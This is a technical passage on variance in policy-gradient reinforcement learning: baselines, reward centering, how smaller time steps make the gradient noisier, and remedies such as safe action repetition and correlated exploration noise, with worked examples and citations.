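A baseline also has to be estimated. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) analyzes this for linear systems with quadratic costs. If the baseline is accurate enough, the gradient estimate needs no more trials than it would without one, and the guarantee contains one term for the variance the baseline removes and another for the error in the baseline itself. But estimating the baseline takes additional trials, which reduce the saving. A critic that learns from the same trials as the policy avoids most of these but is less accurate early in training.

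### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state could equal Q(s, a) and remove all the variance that comes from the choice of action. But the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies, because the subtracted term φ(s, a) ∇log π(a | s) averages to ∇E[φ(s, a)] over the actions, which is generally not zero. The learner has to compute that average and add it back. Several papers in 2017 and 2018 did this and reported large gains, in one case a variance up to six orders of magnitude lower.

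Tucker and colleagues checked the published code and found other explanations. One method, Q-Prop, divided the main term by its standard deviation but not the term it added back, which biases the gradient. With the same scaling on both terms, Q-Prop did no better over ten random seeds than TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. The six-orders-of-magnitude reduction came from comparing against a poorly trained value function, and an ordinary state baseline achieved about the same reduction. The same code also fitted its baseline to the current batch before computing the gradient. This biased version scored best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah. A third method's gain disappeared once they corrected two errors in its code.

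The improved scores were often real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, even though the methods were presented as unbiased. Tucker and colleagues tested mostly continuous control tasks, where one action among hundreds rarely decides the return. They expect action-dependent baselines to be more useful where a single action can be fatal, such as at the edge of a cliff.

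### Equal variance, different outcomes

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, questioned whether variance is the right way to judge a baseline. Because the variance is a parabola centered on b*, the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε give the same variance at any given policy. If variance were all that mattered, they should work equally well.

One experiment compared the minimum-variance baseline b* with b* − ½ and b* + ½ on a bandit, a task with a single decision and no state. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started with a probability of about 88% on the action with zero reward and less than 1% on the best one. It was trained with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In a bandit, this method adds a multiple of (r − b)/π(a) to the preference for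 the action just drawn, where r is the reward, b is the baseline and π(a) is the action's probability, so a rare action causes a large step. With b* − ½, the policy quickly settled on one action, which in some of the 15 runs was the one with reward 0.7. With b* + ½, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though more slowly. With b*, some runs also ended at the wrong action.

The sign of r − b explains the difference. With a low baseline, r − b is positive for almost every reward, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken and has fewer chances to discover a better one. Williams's random walk between absorbing barriers failed in the same way. A high baseline makes r − b negative for most rewards, which pushes the policy to try other actions. In a bandit with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 left between 5% and 22% of 100 runs on the wrong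 action, with more failures at larger step sizes. Chung and colleagues also proved that in some bandits with three actions the minimum-variance baseline can fail permanently, while a baseline with more variance succeeds with probability 1. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards works, because every update then favours the best action, whichever action the policy drew.

A similar pattern appeared in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With a baseline one point below b*, the policy ended up reaching no goal. Baselines above b* gave higher returns, but the policies stayed too random to be optimal.

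Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the variance of the natural policy gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, whether or not the learner subtracts the value function as a baseline. The baseline's benefit therefore cannot come from keeping the variance finite. Without a baseline, the algorithm can settle permanently on a worse action. Subtracting the value function makes it reach the best policy with probability 1, with an expected shortfall that falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates.

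Whether the policy gets stuck on a mediocre action depends on how quickly it commits to that action. Suppose that by bad luck the policy draws the same mediocre action t times in a row. Without a baseline, each draw adds at least a fixed amount to that action's preference, so the probability of drawing anything else shrinks exponentially. These shrinking probabilities have a finite sum, which leaves a positive chance that the policy never draws another action. With the value function as baseline, the update is proportional to r − V, and V approaches r as the action takes over. The preference then grows only like log t, and the probability of the other actions falls no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so the policy eventually draws something better. V then rises above the reward of the mediocre action, which starts to lose probability.

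A policy can take a long time to escape a suboptimal action. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on an action worth 0.95, while the best action was worth 0.97. With very noisy rewards, it took about eight million updates to escape. The proofs also assume access to the exact value function and, for noisy rewards, a step size that depends on quantities the learner doesn't know.

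The signal-to-noise ratio is still useful despite these results. It measures how good one update is at a given policy, whereas the critics of variance reduction ask where a long series of updates ends. The strongest failures also involve the natural gradient. In the two-action bandit, the variance of the ordinary policy gradient stays bounded, and Chung and colleagues proved that the method converges, although with a low baseline it can remain near the wrong action for a very long time. When the reward is nearly constant, a baseline of zero is a poor choice for both the signal-to-noise ratio and long-run convergence. Near b*, the two criteria favor different baselines, and it is safer to err on the high side. The value function is usually above b* late in training, because the actions with high returns are by then the likely ones, which have short scores. In the table above, the value function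 is 90.45 and the optimum is 90.05.

### Reward centering

Reward centering subtracts the average reward from every reward. This acts as a baseline in Weaver and Tao's algorithm, which has no critic, but serves a different purpose in algorithms that have one.

It belongs to *continuing* tasks, which have no end, such as keeping a machine running. There the undiscounted return is infinite, so researchers compare policies by the average reward per step, r(π). What distinguishes one state from another is how much more or less than average the controller collects when it starts there. This is the *differential value*:

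ṽ(s) = E[ (r₁ − r(π)) + (r₂ − r(π)) + … | start in s ]

Some authors, including Marbach and Tsitsiklis in 1998, use "differential reward" to mean a sum of rewards measured relative to the average reward. This is unrelated to rewarding the change in a state's merit from one step to the next.

The ordinary discounted value contains the differential value, buried under a constant. As Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Centering*, a result that Blackwell proved in 1962 gives

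V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

where the error e(s) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. They illustrate it with three states that follow each other in a circle, A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of 3 for leaving A and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1. At γ = 0.8 the discounted values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, whereas the differential values are simply 1, −1 and 0. A critic whose predictions are off by 1% at γ = 0.99 makes errors as large as the difference between A and C.

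Centering subtracts r(π) from each reward, which removes the constant from the critic's targets. If the critic is exact, the policy's update does not change, because the advantage is Q − V and both contain the same constant. A baseline helps the policy by removing the constant from the number that multiplies the score, while centering helps the critic, which no longer has to learn the constant first. Tucker and colleagues traced much of the remaining variance to inaccurate value functions, so making the critic's task easier should also improve the baseline. This last step is an inference, because Naik and colleagues did not measure the variance of the policy gradient.

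The learner has to estimate r(π). A running average of the observed rewards works if the learner follows the policy it is evaluating. If it follows a different policy, the running average converges to that policy's average reward, and an error of k in the estimate leaves a constant offset of k/(1 − γ) in every value. In a seven-state test, one such policy had an average reward of about 0.5, while r(π) was 0.25. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate with the critic's prediction error, which also trains the critic. If outcomes keep exceeding the predictions, both the values and the estimated average reward rise.

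Most of their experiments used Q-learning, which learns action values and has no separate policy to adjust. In the main experiment, a controller with a limited number of servers accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. They ran each setting 50 times for 80,000 steps. Typical learned values were 4.78 without centering and 0.17 with it at γ = 0.5, and 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it at γ = 0.999. Only the ordinary, uncentered method performed worse as γ approached 1, and the centered method matched or exceeded it at every discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed the ordinary method's learning curves but left the centered method's about the same.

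Three further tasks, with 15 to 50 runs per setting, gave similar results. In one of them, catching falling fruit, the benefit of centering depended on the designer's choice of zero point for the rewards. With rewards of 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, one version of the ordinary method already did well at high discount factors, and its performance varied widely only after all the rewards were shifted by a constant.

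The evidence for policy-gradient methods is thinner. Naik and colleagues tried PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, on six simulated robots with ten runs each. They found a slight improvement on all six, most clearly on Humanoid, and called the result preliminary. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering more broadly and lists average gains in reward per step of 9% to 158% on simulated robots and 11% on Atari games. These percentages need some care, because adding a constant to the reward also changes them. Naik and colleagues expected centering to help methods without a critic too, but wrote that nobody had yet shown it. Weaver and Tao's algorithm is very close to such a method. In their three-state problem at γ = 0.99, subtracting a running average of the reward greatly reduced the variance, and it made learning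 more consistent on a task of steering a puck to a target.

### Tasks that end

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times the number of steps to the undiscounted return. If all trials have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true in a continuing task with discount factor γ, where every policy gains c/(1 − γ). But if the controller's actions affect how long a trial lasts, the constant can change which policy is best.

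A car that gets −1 per step until it reaches its exit lane has a return of −40 if it takes 40 steps and −100 if it takes 100. The average reward per step is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0 and makes the two trials equally good. Naik and colleagues use the same example, with a grid in place of a road, to warn against centering in episodic tasks. Adding 2 to each original reward would reverse the goal, because the slow trial would earn 100 and the fast one 40.

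Centering can also cause the opposite error, where the agent benefits from ending a trial early. Suppose a car's reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum speed, the average reward is 0.9, and a crash ends the trial without a further penalty. With the original reward, a car stuck in traffic at half speed still gains 0.5 per step by continuing. After centering, it loses 0.4 per step and can stop the loss by crashing.

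A baseline does not have this risk. If the learner subtracts a baseline of −70 from the returns of the two exit-lane trials, the fast one gets +30 and the slow one −30. Both trials have the same number subtracted, regardless of their length, so the fast one still scores higher. Centering subtracts an amount at every step, so the total subtracted is larger for a longer trial.

One way to make centering safe is to turn the task into a continuing one. In their robot experiments, Naik and colleagues returned a fallen robot to the start and gave it a large negative reward, so falling no longer ended the stream of rewards. Another way is to leave the rewards unchanged and separate out the average reward in the critic, as Tucker and colleagues did for tasks with a fixed time limit. Their network predicts an average reward per step and a correction for the state. The value estimate is the average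 multiplied by the discounted time remaining, plus the correction, so the large, predictable part of the value shrinks to zero as the trial approaches its time limit. With five seeds per task, TRPO with this critic outperformed TRPO with an added state baseline or an action-dependent one.

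## Why more frequent decisions make the gradient noisier

The car's controller decides ten times a second, but the task doesn't require that rate. The best possible driving at a hundred decisions a second would be at least as good, because a faster controller can copy a slower one by repeating its actions. Yet policy-gradient methods often learn worse when the time step δ shrinks. Designers choose δ separately for each task. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) note in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* that the standard robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, use steps from 0.008 to 0.05 seconds.

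A smaller time step δ makes each action matter less. It also increases the number of random choices in a trial, which makes the gradient noisier. A baseline removes part of this extra noise, and in some tasks nearly all of it. A state baseline cannot remove the rest, which comes from random events after the action.

### Keeping the task the same

A fair comparison between time steps has to leave the task itself unchanged. If the car gets 0.9 at every step, ten times as many steps give ten times the return. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, therefore treat the reward as a rate r per second, so that each step pays rδ. They also apply the discount factor γ per second, which makes it γ^δ per step. A trial of T seconds then contains N = T/δ decisions, and its return is a sum that approaches an integral as δ shrinks:

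R = Σ γ^(kδ) r(s, a) δ ≈ ∫ γᵗ r dt

With this scaling, the car's ten-second trial has an undiscounted return of 9 instead of 90, and the return stays at 9 at a hundred decisions a second.

Multiplying every reward by δ leaves the SNR unchanged, but the discount factor matters. If it stayed at 0.99 per step with a hundred decisions a second, the weight of a reward ten seconds away would fall from 0.37 to 0.00004, and rewards that far away would barely affect what the controller learns. Rescaling the factor to about 0.999 per step keeps the weight at 0.37.

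As De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, a smaller discrepancy remains because the usual return gives the first reward full weight, although that reward arrives only at the end of the first step. Multiplying the whole return by γ^δ corrects this. If the time between decisions, δ, is fixed, the correction is a constant factor and doesn't change which policy is best. It does matter if δ varies, as it does on real robots. In a simulated task where a servo motor had to reach a target with irregular intervals between decisions, REINFORCE with the corrected return never did worse than with the usual one when both had well-tuned learning rates, and sometimes did much better.

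### One action matters less

Suppose the car again travels at 18 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s² for one step before holding its speed. Accelerating raises the return by about 0.05 with δ = 0.1, and by about 0.005 with δ = 0.01. When both options are equally likely, the advantage of accelerating is half this difference, so it falls from 0.025 to 0.0025. Han and colleagues reported this shrinking difference between actions for traffic.

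Tallec and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any smooth task. Let F(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes under action a. After one step, the new state is

s′ = s + F(s, a) δ + terms smaller than δ

If the value function is smooth, V(s′) differs from V(s) by an amount of order δ. The discount factor γ^δ differs from 1 by an amount of order δ, and the reward rδ is itself of order δ. Putting these into the definition of the action value gives

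Q(s, a) = rδ + γ^δ V(s′) = V(s) + O(δ)

where O(δ) stands for terms that shrink at least in proportion to δ. In the limit Q equals V whatever the action, so it no longer contains any information about which action is better. Dividing the advantage by δ gives a quantity that does have a useful limit, the *advantage rate*. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a value function without jumps. A car about to hit a wall is an exception, since there a very short action can still decide a large part of the return.

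Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, had already made the argument informally and tested its consequences. In his test problem the controller sets the velocity u of a point at position x, and the reward rate is −x² − u². For a small δ and no discount, the best achievable action value is roughly

Q(x, u) ≈ −x² − δ(x + u)²

The best action is u = −x. At x = 1, standing still for one step instead lowers the return by only δ, while the value of the state is about −1. With δ = 0.0001, a 1% error in the learned Q is a hundred times larger than the difference in Q between the two actions.

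Baird compared Q-learning with an algorithm that stores V and the advantage rate separately. He trained both on randomly chosen states and counted the updates until the policy was accurate to three decimal places. Q-learning needed about 10/δ updates, with 1,003 at δ = 0.01 and 96,764 at δ = 0.0001. The other algorithm needed 216 at every δ from 0.03 downward. Each update covers a time δ, so Q-learning always needed about the same amount of simulated time, but its computation grew as δ shrank. These runs had no noise. *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf, 1994) reports a later test, on a game between two controllers, in which Q-learning stopped converging when the time step became small.

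### The signal over a whole trial does not shrink

For a policy gradient, the collapse of Q is less damaging than it looks. The algorithm doesn't pick the action with the highest Q. It adds up a contribution from every decision in the trial, and there are T/δ of them, each proportional to δ. If the decisions share parameters, as they do in a neural network, the factors cancel:

∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(a | s) · (advantage rate) · δ ]

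This sum has a finite limit that is generally not zero. With a hundred decisions a second instead of ten, each decision contributes a tenth as much to the gradient, but there are ten times as many decisions.

The noise problem is much worse for a single decision. In the coin toss between accelerating and holding, cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the gradient by ten but leaves the offset of 9 unchanged. Without a baseline, the number of trials needed for an SNR of 1 rises from 130,000 to about 13 million. The same problem affects a policy with separate parameters for each moment of the trial. Its gradient for each moment also shrinks with δ, so a fixed learning rate makes smaller changes as δ falls. In a portfolio-selection problem, *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (2022) reports that a standard policy gradient performed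 worse at small time steps, while one that scaled its gradients with the step size was robust. Such scaling corrects the length of the update but can't improve the SNR.

With shared parameters, the signal stays the same, so any fall in the SNR must come from the noise. The variance of the summed scores grows in proportion to the number of decisions, as it did for longer trials, so halving δ doubles the variance. Whether this makes the gradient estimate noisier depends on what multiplies the scores.

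### Munos's two-action walk

*Policy Gradient in Continuous Time* (Munos, 2006) gives a small example in which the variance of the gradient estimate can be calculated exactly. A point starts at the origin and makes N moves of length 1/N in one second. Each move goes right with probability α and up with probability 1 − α. The reward is the point's final horizontal position, so the expected return is α, and its gradient with respect to α is 1 for every N.

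The estimate multiplies the final position by the sum of the N scores. Munos found that for large N its variance is about

αN / (1 − α)

and therefore grows without limit as the time step shrinks. Using only the reward-to-go doesn't help, because the single reward comes after every decision. Munos concluded that this kind of estimate is unusable when the time step is too small.

At α = ½ the whole calculation is short. Let D be the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves up. The final position is ½ + D/(2N). Each score is +2 for a move to the right and −2 for a move up, so the scores add up to 2D. The estimate is their product:

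ĝ = (½ + D/(2N)) · 2D = D + D²/N

The first term has variance N. The second has variance 2 − 2/N, and the two are uncorrelated, because D is as likely to be positive as negative. The total is N + 2 − 2/N. (The formula printed in Munos's article has the right leading term but wrong smaller ones. For N = 1 it gives a variance of −4, where the true value is 1.)

The term D, which causes all of the growth, comes from the ½ in the final position. That ½ is the average reward. Subtracting it as a baseline leaves only D²/N:

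| Moves N | Variance without a baseline | Variance with the mean reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 102 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.0 |

With the baseline, the SNR levels off at ½, the same limit that exploration noise sets for a single Gaussian action with one parameter. Munos's conclusion therefore holds only for an estimator without a baseline.

The baseline works so well here because the environment adds no randomness. With more moves, the sum of the scores typically grows like √N. But the random moves also average out better, so the final position typically misses ½ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N. The product of the sum and this error therefore stays about the same size.

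A little noise in the environment undoes this. Suppose a gust of wind shifts the final position by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The shift doesn't depend on the moves, so it doesn't shrink as N grows. The estimator multiplies it by 2D, which adds 0.04N to the variance. The addition is 0.4 with ten moves, but with a thousand it is 40, twenty times the rest of the variance that remains after using the baseline.

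### When the environment is random

Park and colleagues turned this observation into a general result. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the variance of the gradient estimate, summed over all parameters:

Var(ĝ) ≥ T c / (δ · σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the action noise, or the smallest such variance if an action has several components. The constant c measures how random the environment is. If we fixed all the random numbers that the controller uses to choose its actions and ran the trial many times, the returns would still differ because of events outside the controller. The theorem requires the variance of these returns to be at least c, whatever the fixed numbers were.

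The result also assumes a Gaussian policy, with an independent draw at every step and a variance that does not depend on the state. A neural network computes the mean action, and its last layer contains a bias, a parameter that shifts the mean by the same amount in every state. The estimator multiplies every score by the full return and subtracts no baseline.

The proof looks only at the bias for the action component with the smallest variance. Write the action noise at step i as σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a standard Gaussian draw. The score for this bias is then εᵢ/σ, and the estimate is

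ĝ = R · (ε₁ + … + ε_N) / σ

With the draws held fixed, only R varies, and its variance is at least c, so the variance of the estimate is at least c(ε₁ + … + ε_N)²/σ². The squared sum of N independent draws averages N, and N = T/δ, which gives the bound. The other parameters can only add to the total variance.

Subtracting a constant from R doesn't change how much R varies once the draws are fixed, so the same proof works with a constant baseline. The proof doesn't cover reward-to-go or a baseline that changes with the state. Park and colleagues thought the gradient noise probably grows in those cases too, but they didn't prove it.

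The bound is also weaker than it seems if c depends on δ. Wind that pushes a car about for ten seconds disturbs the return by about the same amount however often the controller acts, so c stays fixed and the variance grows like 1/δ. But if the noise comes from speedometer errors of a fixed size, drawn independently at each step, the errors average out better with more readings, so c shrinks in proportion to δ and the bound stays constant.

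Randomness in the starting state also counts towards c, so the theorem can apply to simulated robots with deterministic physics. But a perfect baseline would cancel the starting state's contribution.

### A worked example with three estimators

A simple task can show how much each remedy achieves. For ten seconds the controller chooses a number a at every step, from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ = 0 and variance 1. The reward rate is 10 + a. The environment adds noise to the rewards with a variance of 1 per second, so the reward for one step is

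(10 + a) δ + noise of variance δ

Raising θ by 1 raises the return by 10, so the true gradient is 10 for every δ. There is no discount, and each action affects only the reward of its own step.

The table shows the variance of the estimate from one trial, with the SNR in brackets. The first two estimators multiply each score by the reward-to-go. The perfect baseline is the exact value function, which here is 10 times the remaining time. The third estimator multiplies each score only by the reward from the same step, minus its mean of 10δ.

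| Estimator | δ = 1 s | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 38,620 (0.0026) | 338,907 (0.00030) | 3,343,390 (0.00003) |
| Perfect baseline | 120 (0.83) | 557 (0.18) | 5,055 (0.020) |
| Own step only | 30 (3.3) | 12 (8.3) | 10.2 (9.8) |

The baseline greatly reduces the number of trials needed for an SNR of 1 at every time step δ, from about 33,000 to 51 at δ = 0.01. But for small δ, the numbers in both of the first two rows still rise about tenfold each time δ shrinks tenfold.

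The variance in the second row has two parts. The controller's random actions contribute 50 + 15δ, which changes little as δ shrinks. The reward noise contributes 50/δ + 5, which accounts for nearly all of the 5,055 at the smallest step. Without reward noise, the variances would be 65, 51.5 and 50.2, and the baseline would solve the problem as it does in Munos's walk. If the noise came from independent measurement errors instead of accumulating over time, each step's noise would have variance δ² instead of δ, and the variances would be 120, 102 and 100.

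Park and colleagues' bound for this task is 100/δ, because the noise over ten seconds has variance 10. The values in the second row are below this bound at the two smaller steps. The theorem concerns the full return, so these values don't contradict it. Using the reward-to-go removes the noise that came before each decision, which is half of the total on average. This halves the term that grows as δ shrinks but doesn't change how that term depends on δ.

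The noise in the second row grows because every decision gets credit or blame for all the later noise. At δ = 0.01, a gust in the last second multiplies the scores of more than 900 earlier decisions, none of which caused it. The third estimator leaves out those products and multiplies each score only by the noise of its own step. That noise has variance δ, so the total over 10/δ steps is 10 for any δ. The rest of the variance, 20δ, vanishes as the step shrinks, so more frequent decisions make this estimator less noisy.

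Even the offset becomes harmless for it, because the offset in a single step is only 10δ. If the mean reward were not subtracted, the third row would be 1,030, 112 and 20.2.

Crediting an action with only the reward from its own step is exact in this task only because actions have no later effects. It would be badly wrong for the car, because accelerating for a hundredth of a second hardly changes the reward during that hundredth, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the higher speed afterwards. A perfect critic could solve this, since the value of the next state already includes the later benefits. The learner would multiply each score by rδ + γ^δ V(s′) − V(s), and the later noise would drop out as in the third row. To keep the noise from growing, the learner has to limit the later randomness that each score multiplies, and in most tasks it must know, or learn, how present actions affect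 later rewards to do so.

### More decisions also mean weaker exploration

We can also describe the growth in variance as a loss of exploration, because a controller that changes its action more often tries out a narrower range of overall behaviour. In the worked example, the policy's parameter θ shifts every action in the trial, so the return depends on the average action. With N independent draws, the variance of that average is 1/N times the variance of a single draw. Over ten seconds, the average action has a standard deviation of 0.32 at δ = 1 but only 0.03 at δ = 0.01.

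The full-return estimator gives exactly the same estimate as it would for a controller that makes one choice per trial, the average action, with exploration variance 1/N. The formula for a single Gaussian action therefore applies, and with a perfect baseline it gives an SNR of δ/(1 + 2δ), or about 0.0098 at δ = 0.01. Making decisions more often thus has the same effect on this estimate as making the policy less random.

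Park and colleagues treat weak exploration as a second reason for failure, separate from the variance, and illustrate it with a walk on a line. The walker moves for two seconds at speed 1, going left or right with equal probability at every step. It gets a reward only if it ends at least one unit from its starting point. They prove that the probability of getting the reward goes to zero as δ goes to zero.

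The walker's success rate falls quickly as the number of steps grows, from 63% with four steps of half a second to 4% with 20 steps and about one in 1.8 million with 100 steps. At that point the learner faces the same problem as in the sparse task with many choices, and no baseline can help. A walker that kept its direction for half a second at a time would still succeed in 63% of trials, however small δ was.

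Their third reason is the number of decisions. A ten-second trial contains 100 decisions at δ = 0.1 and 20,000 at δ = 0.0005, the smallest step in their experiments. Processing the same number of trials therefore takes 200 times as many policy evaluations. The extra computation limits how many trials a learner can average, though it doesn't itself make the gradient noisier.

### Measurements on simulated robots

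Park and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient estimate on eight MuJoCo tasks, using eight untrained policies per task with 100 trials each. They tested two estimators, the plain full-return version and PPO with its usual variance reduction. The variance rose at small time steps for both.

These measurements support the theory, with some limits. The physics in these tasks is deterministic and only the starting state is random, so the measurements don't isolate the environment noise in Theorem 1. For the plain estimator, the offset in the return probably causes much of the rise in variance. The measurements also cover only policies at the start of training, and they include the variance but not the size of the gradient.

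In training runs with steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds, standard policy-gradient algorithms performed worse as δ fell. Noise was probably not the only cause. Park and colleagues also ran PPO with a learning rate reduced in proportion to δ, which averages over more updates before the policy changes much, but it still performed poorly at the smallest steps. They suggest that weak exploration was the reason. This fits the example of the walk, but the experiment doesn't separate exploration from other possible causes.

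Small time steps also make a learned critic's gradient noisier. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, studied critics that learn from one step at a time by comparing V(s) with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the state moves partly at random, the predictable part of the change in V over a step of length δ is proportional to δ, but the random part is proportional to √δ. With both rates equal to 1, a step of 0.01 seconds has a predictable change of 0.01 and a random change of typically 0.1. The SNR of a single comparison therefore falls in proportion to δ. Cheng and colleagues proved the equivalent result for the critic's gradient, whose variance grows like 1/δ if the learner divides each comparison by δ to keep the signal constant.

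The theorem applies to one sampled moment, while the table above covers a whole trial. A trial with a smaller δ also provides more moments to learn from, and a critic that used all of them could make up for the extra noise. Practical algorithms usually draw batches of a fixed size, 256 in these experiments, so they do not get this benefit automatically.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect on four simulated control tasks, adding random forces to the physics in some runs. DDPG and SAC, two widely used algorithms with one-step critics, learned reasonably well at the standard time steps but did substantially worse with smaller steps and stronger noise. They also recorded the noise-to-signal ratio of the critic's gradient during training. As δ shrank, this ratio became clearly larger for a one-step critic than for an otherwise similar critic that compared values several steps apart.

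## Reducing the noise without changing the reward

*Fixed action repetition* lets a controller run at a high frequency while making few decisions. The controller draws an action, holds it for a set time h, then draws another. A ten-second trial contains 10/h random choices, however small δ is, so later noise multiplies fewer scores. The average action also varies more from trial to trial, which strengthens exploration.

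In the worked example with a reward rate of 10 + a, holding each action for h seconds has the same effect on the estimate as a time step of h. The table applies this to a controller with δ = 0.01 and a perfect baseline. The last column gives the distance a car at 18 m/s can travel before its controller responds to something new.

| Hold time | Variance of the estimate | Trials needed for an SNR of 1 | Distance before reacting |
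|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 5,055 | 51 | 0.18 m |
| 0.1 s | 557 | 6 | 1.8 m |
| 1 s | 120 | 2 | 18 m |

That task never requires a quick reaction, so holding each action longer only helps. In traffic, the quantity in the last column limits how long the agent can hold an action. Repeating actions also does not remove the offset from the return, so the learner still needs a baseline.

### Learning when to stop repeating

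*Learning to Repeat* (2017) introduced FiGAR, in which the policy chooses both an action and the number of steps to hold it, with the number drawn from a fixed list such as 1 to 30. The time these steps take still depends on the step length δ. Holding an action for 30 steps takes 1.5 seconds at δ = 0.05 but 0.015 seconds at δ = 0.0005. Park and colleagues therefore compared their own method with FiGAR-C, a variant that chooses a duration in seconds.

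Neither version can stop an action early, but Park and colleagues' *safe action repetition* can, because it replaces the duration with a region of states. The policy draws an action and a radius d, and the controller repeats the action until the state is more than d from where it was when the action was drawn. The distance is the average change per state variable, after rescaling the variables to make them comparable. The controller still checks the state at every δ, but it makes a new random choice only when the state leaves the region. On an empty road, a car could hold its speed for a long time. If another vehicle cut in, the gap ahead would change abruptly and end the repetition at the next step.

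A one-second task shows how this affects the gradient. An alarm goes off at a random moment, and the controller must press a switch within x seconds. Pressing late or before the alarm brings a huge penalty. At each decision, the controller also draws a number from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the trial ends with a random reward of variance 1 that is unrelated to its actions. With preset durations, the controller can't safely hold an action for longer than x, so it makes at least 1/x decisions. The variance of its gradient estimate is then also at least 1/x, or 100 for x = 0.01. With a suitable region, it makes only two decisions, one at the start and one at the alarm, and the variance is 2. The example assumes that the policy has learned a suitable region, and it compares only noise because the true gradient is zero.

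Park and colleagues tested safe action repetition on eight MuJoCo tasks with PPO and TRPO, and on four of them with A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, using eight runs per setting. The smallest time step was between 0.0005 and 0.002 seconds, depending on the task. Unlike the ordinary algorithms, the versions with safe repetition mostly kept their performance as δ shrank and often did best at the smallest step, though they did slightly worse at small steps in a few tasks, such as Swimmer. At the smallest steps, PPO with safe repetition also beat ordinary PPO for the same amount of simulated time, so its advantage did not come merely from covering more time per decision.

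Without added randomness, safe repetition did about as well as FiGAR-C or better on most tasks. Its advantage often became much larger when random forces pushed the robots or noise disturbed their actions. In one test on a balancing pendulum, Park and colleagues raised the probability of a push from 2.5% to 20%. As they did, FiGAR-C learned shorter and shorter durations, so it again had to make the many decisions that repetition was meant to avoid, while the regions learned by safe repetition did not shrink in the same way.

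The designer still has to choose a timescale with these methods. Both limited each action to 0.05 seconds, the standard time step in three of the eight tasks, and removing the limit made both methods worse on most tasks. Safe repetition also needs a meaningful distance between states, which is hard to define for camera images, and it can't respond to an event that the state doesn't include.

### Exploration noise that lasts

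A controller can also keep deciding at every step but make its random deviations similar from one step to the next. The usual choice is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the deviation z drifts back towards zero while receiving small random pushes:

dz = −κz dt + random pushes

The constant κ sets how quickly the influence of the process's past values decays. Since κ is a rate per second, a smaller time step doesn't make the deviations average out faster.

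Tallec and colleagues proved that independent random choices, by contrast, stop producing exploration as δ shrinks. Suppose a controller takes a random action with probability ε at each step and its preferred action otherwise. In the limit, its path becomes deterministic, as if it always applied a fixed blend of the preferred action and the average random one. When actions are discrete, they suggest adding an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to each action's estimated advantage and taking the action with the highest total.

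The effect on a policy gradient can be large. In the worked example, suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 1 and κ is 1 per second. The average action over ten seconds then has a standard deviation of 0.42 for any small δ, compared with 0.03 for independent draws at δ = 0.01. Each action is also largely predictable from the one before, so its score is small, and the variance of the summed scores is about κT/2 + 1 = 6 instead of 1,000. With a perfect constant baseline, the SNR of the full-return estimate rises from 0.0098 to 0.37.

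This calculation requires the policy's state to include the previous deviation. Computing the scores as if the draws were independent biases the estimate.

Correlated noise thus reduces the same gradient noise as repetition and strengthens exploration, without delaying the controller's reactions. However, it doesn't reduce the number of decisions, and an unlucky deviation lasts longer. Park and colleagues compared safe repetition with PPO using correlated noise at the smallest time step of each task. They tuned the correlation strength separately for each task but used one maximum radius for safe repetition on all eight. Safe repetition still did better, often by a large margin.

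### Learning the advantage rate

Deep advantage updating, the method of Tallec and colleagues, addresses errors in the critic. It extends Baird's algorithm to neural networks, which learn the value function V and the advantage rate A separately:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δ A(s, a)

The split isn't unique, because adding f(s)/δ to A and subtracting f(s) from V leaves Q unchanged. The method fixes this by subtracting the network's output for the policy's own action, so that action always has an advantage rate of zero.

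The learning rates must shrink in proportion to δ. Tallec and colleagues proved that if the rates shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short physical time, and that if the rates shrink faster, the parameters stay at their initial values in the limit.

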